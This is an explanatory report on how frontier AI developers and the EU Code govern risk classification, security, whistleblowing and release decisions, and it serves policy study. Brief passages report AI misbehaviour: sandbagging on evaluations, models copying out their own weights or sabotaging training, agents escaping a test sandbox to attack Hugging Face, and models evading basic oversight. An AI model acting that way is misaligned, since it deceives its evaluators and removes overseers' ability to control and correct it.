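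Anthropic has a single post at the centre of its voluntary rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the policy in 2023, and the company kept the post through later versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the officer does the following:

- approves relevant development and deployment decisions, together with the chief executive
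- proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it
- reviews major contracts for consistency with it
- oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources
- receives and deals with reports that someone has broken it

This gives one officer a lot of power, because the same person interprets a rule, approves a model under it and hears any complaint that the approval broke it. The Code would divide these jobs between owners, monitors and auditors. Anthropic partly makes up for combining them with regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy's governance section doesn't bar the officer from running research. Under the Code's presumed arrangement, an officer who did so could own systemic risk but could not be the executive who monitors it.

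The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to keep the Code's application coherent. The taskforce seems the natural place to settle such conflicts.

### What each officer brings to the committee

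The security chief tells the committee whether the company can protect the model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so a theft could defeat the safeguards the committee reviewed for the public release.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires a company to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government, and the goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. Appendix 4 lists measures for meeting the goal, such as a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and a review of that access at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves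 the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that signatories give to the AI Office. Commitment 6 exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.

The committee should ask which of these measures work today, when someone last tried to defeat them and what happened. Security certifications are a poor substitute for those answers. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI listed its certifications and wrote that it ran models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default. By July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Samwald and colleagues count models among possible insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its training. A security chief can therefore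 contribute on loss of control as well as theft.

The compliance officer tells the committee which laws apply and whether staff followed the rules. These answers can differ between the EU and California, as they do for large-scale manipulation of voters.

Whether a developer followed its rules is also a separate question from whether its model is safe. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, where it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. A compliance officer could establish both lapses from the records. The delay hardly matters, but weak testing can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and estimating by how much requires someone who understands the tests. Anthropic thought the risk of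 a substantial underestimate was low. That kind of judgment belongs to the committee, which may also find that staff followed every rule and the model is still too dangerous to release.

### When the model is ready before its security

A model sometimes reaches a higher risk tier months before the security team can put in place the defences that tier requires. Postponing the release doesn't solve this, because the weights already exist and can be stolen before launch.

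METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, sets different deadlines for different safeguards. One of its tiers covers models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own as cheaply as human experts. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the weights, but it can wait until just before outside release to introduce identity checks on customers. METR cautions that its example safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers.

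The Code lets a developer phase in security as a model becomes more capable, but the developer must estimate in its framework when the model will reach the next tier. The security chief should receive that estimate and report to the committee before the training run begins, when the plan is still fairly easy to change. If the model reaches the tier earlier than estimated, the committee can recommend pausing further training, deleting spare copies of the weights or reducing the number of people and machines with access to them.

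Companies may also be tempted to lower the security goal. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a state. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could stop a determined employee backed by a government. But such a change alters what "ready" means, so a committee should consider it separately from any launch, using a paper from the security chief that lists the attackers the company no longer expects to stop.

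The security chief should not report to the head of research or products, and should be able to take an unresolved gap to the directors. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Such a council can find money and staff, but if executives sponsor it, another body needs to resolve disputes with those executives. Anthropic's current policy does require both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A company that knew its security was weak might well be tempted to argue that its model adds little risk.

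### When a release is legal but the committee wants more

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can go beyond the "baseline legal requirements" that its Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet, so a model that satisfies the compliance officer can still worry the committee. For example, a product manager may have legal sign-off while the committee wants two more weeks of attacks on the safeguards, and colleagues may wonder why a compliant product is late.

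A compliance officer who has found no legal obstacle should say so in the sign-off instead of writing "approved", which can lead people to think that the safety question is settled.

The legal minimum is also less fixed than the product manager may think. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and that signatories should interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company has to justify in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, which will be very hard to do honestly if its own committee has recorded that they are unacceptable without another safeguard. In California, a developer's published rules bind it, so the compliance officer should also check whether the company's framework promised that safeguard.

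Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer that the committee write less down. The chair should send the recommendation straight to the executive who decides and to the directors, with the legal opinion as a separate document, so that the legal department can't soften the recommendation before they see it. OpenAI's directors can then require the extra safeguard.

### When the compliance officer's boss made the decision

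The hardest case is when a chief executive approves a release after staff have skipped a step the published framework requires. The compliance officer ought to object, but she would be accusing someone who may set her pay and can perhaps dismiss her.

British financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem at banks and other firms, where the exposed person is the chief risk officer. An older version of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Risk control* guidance advised that the board or one of its committees should approve the chief risk officer's pay, and that removing the officer should require the board's approval. The Financial Conduct Authority goes further in its handbook. It considers it appropriate in many cases for removal or other disciplinary action to require a majority of the board, including a majority of its non-executive members. International banking principles reproduced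 by Better Regulation similarly call for a chief risk officer with enough stature, independence and resources, and with access to the board.

A frontier developer could apply nearly all of this to its compliance officer. She could still report to the general counsel or the chief executive on daily business, but the non-executive directors would control her pay and dismissal. She should also meet them regularly without executives in the room. If she contacts them only in an emergency, her first call will seem openly hostile, and she will be tempted to delay it.

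Someone else should investigate any decision the compliance officer advised on. Internal auditors are the obvious choice, since they report to the directors and, as Schuett argues, give part-time directors an ally inside the company. Outside auditors can also do it, though they may see the company only at one point in time.

The same protection would strengthen Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's governance section has no rule on who may remove the officer. If the chief executive can do that alone, the officer's power to refuse a model is much weaker than it seems. Requiring the board's consent, preferably after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would be an easy improvement.

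### Staff reports of rule-breaking

These arrangements depend on someone noticing when a step is skipped, and that person will often be a junior engineer. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

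The officer responsible for the policy also receives anonymous reports about breaches of it, which is awkward. Anthropic has since improved how it handles reports about the officer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, examined an earlier version of the arrangement in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In that version, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, so a concerned employee had to trust one senior executive to investigate another.

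Anthropic expanded the channels in February 2026. Staff can now choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect anyone who files a report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly.

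The policy guarantees a board recipient for complaints about the officer but not for complaints about the chief executive, who shares final approval. An employee could instead complain to the executive who does not report to the officer, but that executive probably reports to the chief executive. The directors should eventually learn of the complaint through the quarterly updates, though possibly after the model is released. Extending the guarantee to complaints about the chief executive would fix this.

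Employees have some reason to be cautious about internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a large whistleblower programme, showing that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because most people report internally first anyway, including 75 per cent of those in successful cases in 2021. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't show how much riskier internal reporting is, but they do show that internal channels don't always protect people from retaliation.

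At the end of 2025, AIWI found that only two of the six major AI companies it compared, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. The Code gives signatories examples of a healthy risk culture, including an annual reminder to staff of the whistleblower policy, anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk on reasonable grounds. These are only examples, but EU whistleblower law applies separately.

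A report also has to reach the committee in time to affect its decision. If an engineer reports that the evaluation team tested an older version of the model, the compliance officer may need weeks to establish who broke which rule. The committee needs the substance of the report immediately, without the engineer's name, because it has to decide whether the test results still apply to the model it is about to recommend. A company can arrange this by having whoever receives a report about a model under review tell the committee's chair the same day. If the report is about the chair, it should go to the directors instead.

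## Classifying a model's risk

Once a review committee has test results for the right version of a model, it can classify the model. Developers have to make two classifications, which people often confuse. The first is whether frontier AI law covers the model, which depends mostly on how much computing power the company used to train it. The second is the company's own risk tier, which depends on what the model can do. A model covered by the law can easily be in the lowest risk tier, and a model trained with far less computing power than the legal threshold can still reach a dangerous tier.

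### Legal status

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a big training run, so they usually know before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. The compliance officer therefore needs the research team's computing plan and can't wait for the final count.

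A provider can contest the label by submitting arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps the label. Since the label rests on a comparison with the most advanced models, the natural argument is that the model is mediocre even though training it took a great deal of computing power. Good filters would be a weaker argument, because they don't change what the model can do.

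The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

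California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have systemic-risk status in the EU but fall outside the California law. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the law if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, so developers have to keep a running total. California has no procedure for contesting the label, because the law sets a fixed count rather than a presumption.

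The computing power used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because better training methods can produce the same capability with less of it. It is a convenient legal trigger because a company can measure it before the model exists. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### Which models the company's own rules cover

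The Safety Advisory Group, which settles doubts about whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, has to ask whether a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- any frontier model it plans to release
- an AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
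- a significant change in how customers can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights
- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

Smaller versions of a model that OpenAI has already placed below High ordinarily need no further safety measures.

The group's decision applies only under the company's own rules. The group can't exempt a model from the Frontier Governance Framework, because the statutes define which models that document covers.

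Google assesses every new frontier model before its first outside release. For later versions, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires another full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful capability and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't name, accepts the remaining risk. These exceptions are sensible for a company that updates its models constantly, but the committee should keep a list of each time Google uses one, because each time it decides against a full assessment.

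### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's procedure for a covered model begins with automated tests. Staff try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a risk tier.

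Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as a faulty test. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the matching safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluator. Staff start work on the safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross the threshold, without waiting for the group's finding.

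The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. If the model scored below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude that it is not High, but does not have to. OpenAI explains that failing some tests can help rule out a tier, but passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. For example, a model that answers written virology questions badly probably can't guide a novice through laboratory work, but one that answers them well may not be able to either.

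This leaves the group a lot of discretion when a model exceeds an indicative threshold and somebody argues that the test was too easy. The argument may be right, but if the group accepts it, the company has changed the threshold after seeing the score. A committee should be able to do this only in writing, with the old threshold, the new one and the evidence side by side.

Test results can also understate a model's abilities. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on an evaluation than it would in real use. If staff find it, they must either find a way to bring out the model's full ability or use a conservative upper estimate of it. Even without sandbagging, OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound, because better scaffolding usually appears after the tests.

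### How companies write their tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. The upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

| Tier | What the model can do | Preparedness Framework equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help no better than public resources, or material technical help to attacks that use known methods | None |
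| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | High |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical |

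OpenAI describes these thresholds as measurable, but the descriptions contain no numbers. The meaning of "reasonably hardened" and the number of systems that counts as "many" have to come from the indicative thresholds, which neither framework gives. To find out how strict Tier 2 is, an outsider would have to ask for the list of tests and the score set for each.

Google bases its tiers on how much harm is possible. A critical capability level is the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post updated that month, describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. For biological and similar weapons, the tracked level is a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A model reaches the other tracked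 level, which concerns control, when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google has a critical level for cyberattacks but no tracked level. A model that made moderately harmful attacks much easier would therefore not reach any level, though a model with the equivalent effect on chemical weapons would reach one. Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks, and cyberattacks seem the obvious candidate.

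Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that it has warning before a model reaches a critical level between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and makes a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may be just to update the alert threshold. Doing this once is reasonable, but if it happened with three models in a row, a committee ought to ask whether the threshold still gave useful warning.

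Anthropic used to tie each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a fixed package of safeguards. The first version of its policy required a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic stopped defining future levels this way in February 2026 because it had found a list of specific controls "overly rigid". The current policy has four thresholds and describes, for each one, the argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is contained.

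- *Non-novel weapons.* The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- *Novel weapons.* With the model, a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
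- *Misalignment in high-stakes settings.* The company relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough independence and guile that they could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible consequences.
- *Automated research.* AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The misalignment threshold depends partly on how a company uses its model. Two companies could have identical models, but only one would cross the threshold because it had let the model review its successor's training code. A committee that classifies models only by their test scores will miss this.

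GovAI reports a good reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Crossing a threshold now has milder consequences for the company, so its staff have less reason to argue that a model is below it, though crossing it also guarantees less protection. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, but the stronger measures are mostly recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to adopting them alone.

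Developers use different baselines. OpenAI uses 2021 for biological weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023 for novel weapons, and Google uses a world without generative AI for misuse. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the last one, find a small difference every time, and never reach a threshold.

### What the European Code requires

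The Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as estimates of the chance of harm. The company must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so it always has a description of the next level of danger. If tiers don't suit a risk that the company identified itself, it may use another kind of criterion, but it must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess, which include harmful manipulation.

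OpenAI's public framework looks weak on both points. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code calls for them. OpenAI calls this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better, which may well be right. Google has a provisional level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. OpenAI's cyber tiers stop at three. If Astra is Critical, as OpenAI thought possible in August, it belongs in Tier 3, and OpenAI needs a Tier 4. OpenAI's published framework is a summary, so the full version may fill these gaps.

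The Code's safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed part of its ability, or that safeguards fail. The Code gives no formula or number for setting the margin.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests could be scaled up by that much before reaching the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had used rough predictions because its methods couldn't give confident ones. The company then replaced the figure with informal estimates. A precise margin is not much use if nobody can measure it, but an informal one is easy to shrink when a launch is close. The practical compromise is to fix the method for setting the margin beforehand and use the evidence to set its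 size.

### A worked example

Heron is an invented model, and all the numbers here are invented too. Its developer uses tiers like OpenAI's and has decided that a score of 50 per cent on a set of 200 cyber tasks indicates Tier 2. Heron solves 88 of the 200, or 44 per cent. The product team says Heron is below the threshold and the committee can move on.

The committee first considers sampling error, because another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for Heron is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 37 to 51 per cent, so it just includes the 50 per cent threshold. On this evidence alone, Heron is probably below the threshold, but a committee could defensibly ask for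 more tests.

The score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Better prompting, discovered after the developer had tested its earlier models, added 8 points to their scores. If Heron gains as much, it will score 52 per cent without any change to the model. Allowing for the same sampling error, there would then be about a 70 per cent chance that its true rate is at least 50 per cent. Heron needs only 6 of those 8 points to reach the threshold, so the product team would have to explain why this model will gain much less than its predecessors did. One possible explanation is that the testers have already used the techniques that produced the earlier gains, in which case adding the 8 points would count them twice.

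The product team offers to run more tasks, which would reduce the uncertainty from chance but do nothing about elicitation. With 300 tasks and the same 44 per cent, the top of the interval would fall to just under 50 per cent. The result would look much more reassuring, but it would still leave out the 8 points from elicitation.

The interval does not capture some other errors. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but if 40 of them involve the same software, Heron may solve or fail them together, and the true interval is wider. The tasks may also be easier or harder than real attacks, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

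The committee treats Tier 2 as reached because it can't rule out that Heron can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Its record should say plainly that it has not found that Heron can do this. Wrongly leaving Heron in Tier 1 would be worse than wrongly placing it in Tier 2, because attackers would get the capability without the safeguards and the company would learn of the mistake from the victims. If the committee wrongly chooses Tier 2, the company builds safeguards it didn't need and annoys some legitimate security researchers. The committee orders a deep dive by human experts, which can move Heron back to Tier 1, and turns to whether the Tier 2 safeguards are good enough.

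The developer would have done better to write the rule before the score arrived. With an expected gain of 8 points, it could have set a working threshold of 42 per cent and treated anything above it as Tier 2. Heron, at 44 per cent, would then have been classified as Tier 2 without a debate. A committee that also wanted to allow for chance would subtract another 7 points and act at 35 per cent, though this would produce more false alarms.

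### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic made a decision like this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold that required them. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. It ruled out the next level up, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI has since described the same practice, writing that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

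Precaution has become harder to apply since then because more models are near more thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It kept the classification but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the main thing the higher classification would have required. This was a reasonable solution. When a safeguard is easy to adopt and the classification is uncertain, a company can adopt the safeguard without first settling the classification.

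In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the non-novel weapons threshold. The open question for its successors was whether they had crossed the novel weapons threshold, and in November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not.

The evidence came largely from exercises with experts. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another about rare earths, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model had poor judgment about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

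In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but had a different complaint, that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, the company judges that the improvement is not enough, and the next comparison starts from there. "The frog continues to boil," he wrote. He expects that some model will eventually overcome the weaknesses that make the current ones safe, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch this in advance.

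The doubt is fair, and it would apply to nearly any company. Anthropic's written threshold has a fixed baseline, but no fixed test score corresponds to it. Working days saved are an informative measure only if someone has decided whether 15 is a lot. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, and pointed to the reliance on evaluations that take a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for novel weapons that it knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May. Expert exercises are more realistic evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and with 16 people in a scenario they are too small to detect a modest change.

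A committee can easily answer Mowshowitz's question by having each member write down, before the exercise begins, a result that would persuade them the model had crossed the threshold. If nobody can name one, the exercise will not inform the decision, and the committee should redesign it.

A company can also change its risk assessment without any change in the scores. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after learning of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

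### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's classification for automated research has been much more contentious. The disputed part of the threshold requires the pace of progress to double, compared with both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. At double the pace, one year brings as much progress as two baseline years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Because the gains multiply, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain in one year.

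In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

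By November the figures looked similar to Heron's. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic re-estimated the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could confidently rule out a factor of 2 from those figures. If Anthropic had applied the reasoning it used for Claude Opus 4, it would have treated the threshold as reached.

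The policy gives some support to the other side. The doubling is only one part of the definition, and Anthropic will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that it is. That wording requires a positive finding, while the 2025 decision rested on a failure to rule out that a threshold had been met. But the policy should explain why Anthropic takes a precautionary approach to biology and demands proof for AI research, and it doesn't do so.

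The next day, 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The system card classified one model, while the prospectus described where the company was heading. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

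A committee can test a model for some dangers, but the pace of research depends on the whole company, including its unreleased models and how its staff use them. If a committee approves models one at a time, nobody may be responsible for noticing that the company's overall pace has crossed a threshold. Benchmarks also show acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had failed to identify one significant acceleration until afterwards. "Observe or expect" is therefore a good rule, though its weakness is that outsiders can't check an expectation. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

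The other companies would have reached different answers from the same facts. Google's nearest critical level requires that AI *has been* used to accelerate development substantially beyond historical rates, so a forecast would not be enough. OpenAI's Critical threshold is far higher, requiring either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A factor of 2 would fall far short of that, although it might well meet OpenAI's High threshold, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

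### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also put a model in the right tier and then be accused of ignoring what the tier requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Within days The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework requires at that level. The group argued that this also broke SB 53.

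OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, but proxy measures suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

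The text favours the complaint. In its entry on cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal deployment of a High model, without making long-range autonomy a condition. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI also requires a safeguards report on misalignment for a model that is High in *any* tracked category.

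OpenAI's reading still makes sense as policy. A model that can't act alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack of its own, and the framework accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the arguments a misalignment report can make. OpenAI could therefore have reached the same conclusion within its own procedure by writing the report and basing it on the proxy tests. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to decide whether those tests were good enough, a question OpenAI avoided by deciding that the requirement didn't apply.

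At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would settle a dispute about what a tier requires, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify who would. The simplest protection is for the committee to list, on the same page as the classification, every safeguard the tier triggers, and to give the reason for any that the company believes does not apply. If the reason is that the rule is badly worded, the company should amend the rule before the release.

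## Deciding whether a model may be released

A risk tier describes what an attacker could do with a model that had no safeguards. The release decision depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and on whether the company is willing to accept it. Heron, the hypothetical model that its developer placed in Tier 2 as a precaution, now needs a release decision.

### The acceptance determination

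A company that signs the European Code may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Commitment 4 of the Code (Samwald et al.) applies this rule to developing and using a model as well as to putting it on the market. A company can therefore fail to meet the rule long before launch, or with a model it never intends to sell.

Under Measure 4.1, the company assesses each systemic risk it has identified against the criteria in its framework, normally its risk tiers, with a safety margin. It then judges the overall risk, which can be unacceptable even when every individual risk passes. Suppose a hypothetical company accepts a 2 per cent yearly chance of severe harm from any single risk and 3 per cent from all of them together. Four independent risks of 1 per cent each pass separately, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.99⁴, or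 3.9 per cent, so the model fails.

The Code also lets companies rate risks in words such as "moderate". Because these ratings can't be added up, a company that uses them needs a rule, written beforehand, for how many moderate risks make the overall risk high.

Reducing one risk can make another harder to see. For example, according to Samwald and colleagues, training a model on instances of undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour harder to identify later. The people assessing loss of control should know about such training before they treat a clean test result as evidence of lower risk.

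Measure 4.2 covers what happens if the risks are not acceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. Before proceeding, the company must do what is needed to make the risks acceptable:

- keep the model off the market, restrict it through licences or usage terms, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary
- add safety or security measures
- identify the risks, analyse them and decide on acceptability all over again

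The last step stops a committee from treating its earlier refusal as resolved just because it has added a filter, since attackers may move to a route the filter doesn't cover. The wording also covers foreseeable risks, so a developer can't rely on today's figures if it knows of an unfixed way round its filter or expects better prompting to raise the model's scores within three months.

Commitment 4 doesn't mention a model's benefits or the risks of competitors' models as reasons for accepting the model's risks, but it does require a company to decide whether to accept them. A separate measure requires the company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The committee is well placed to draft that list, because it would want to review the model again under those conditions.

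### Three routes to a decision

OpenAI's staff first identify the ways the proposed release could plausibly lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold it must meet. They record the results, the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the evidence in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument about malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

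OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests on the model with safeguards on, and now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses the test questions will score badly, but its score doesn't show what happens when an attacker spends a week rephrasing them. OpenAI now suggests evidence such as how much effort human testers needed to break a safeguard, how quickly staff blocked a newly discovered trick, and how many accounts a tester could open without detection.

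The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose extra safeguards or different conditions of release. Leadership makes the final decision.

The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower. A model could satisfy the Preparedness Framework and still pose a serious risk under California's definition, so the group needs to assess it against each standard separately.

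Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report. Company experts draft it and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with this criticism, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and approve any plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Including the feedback is a good rule that OpenAI's framework lacks.

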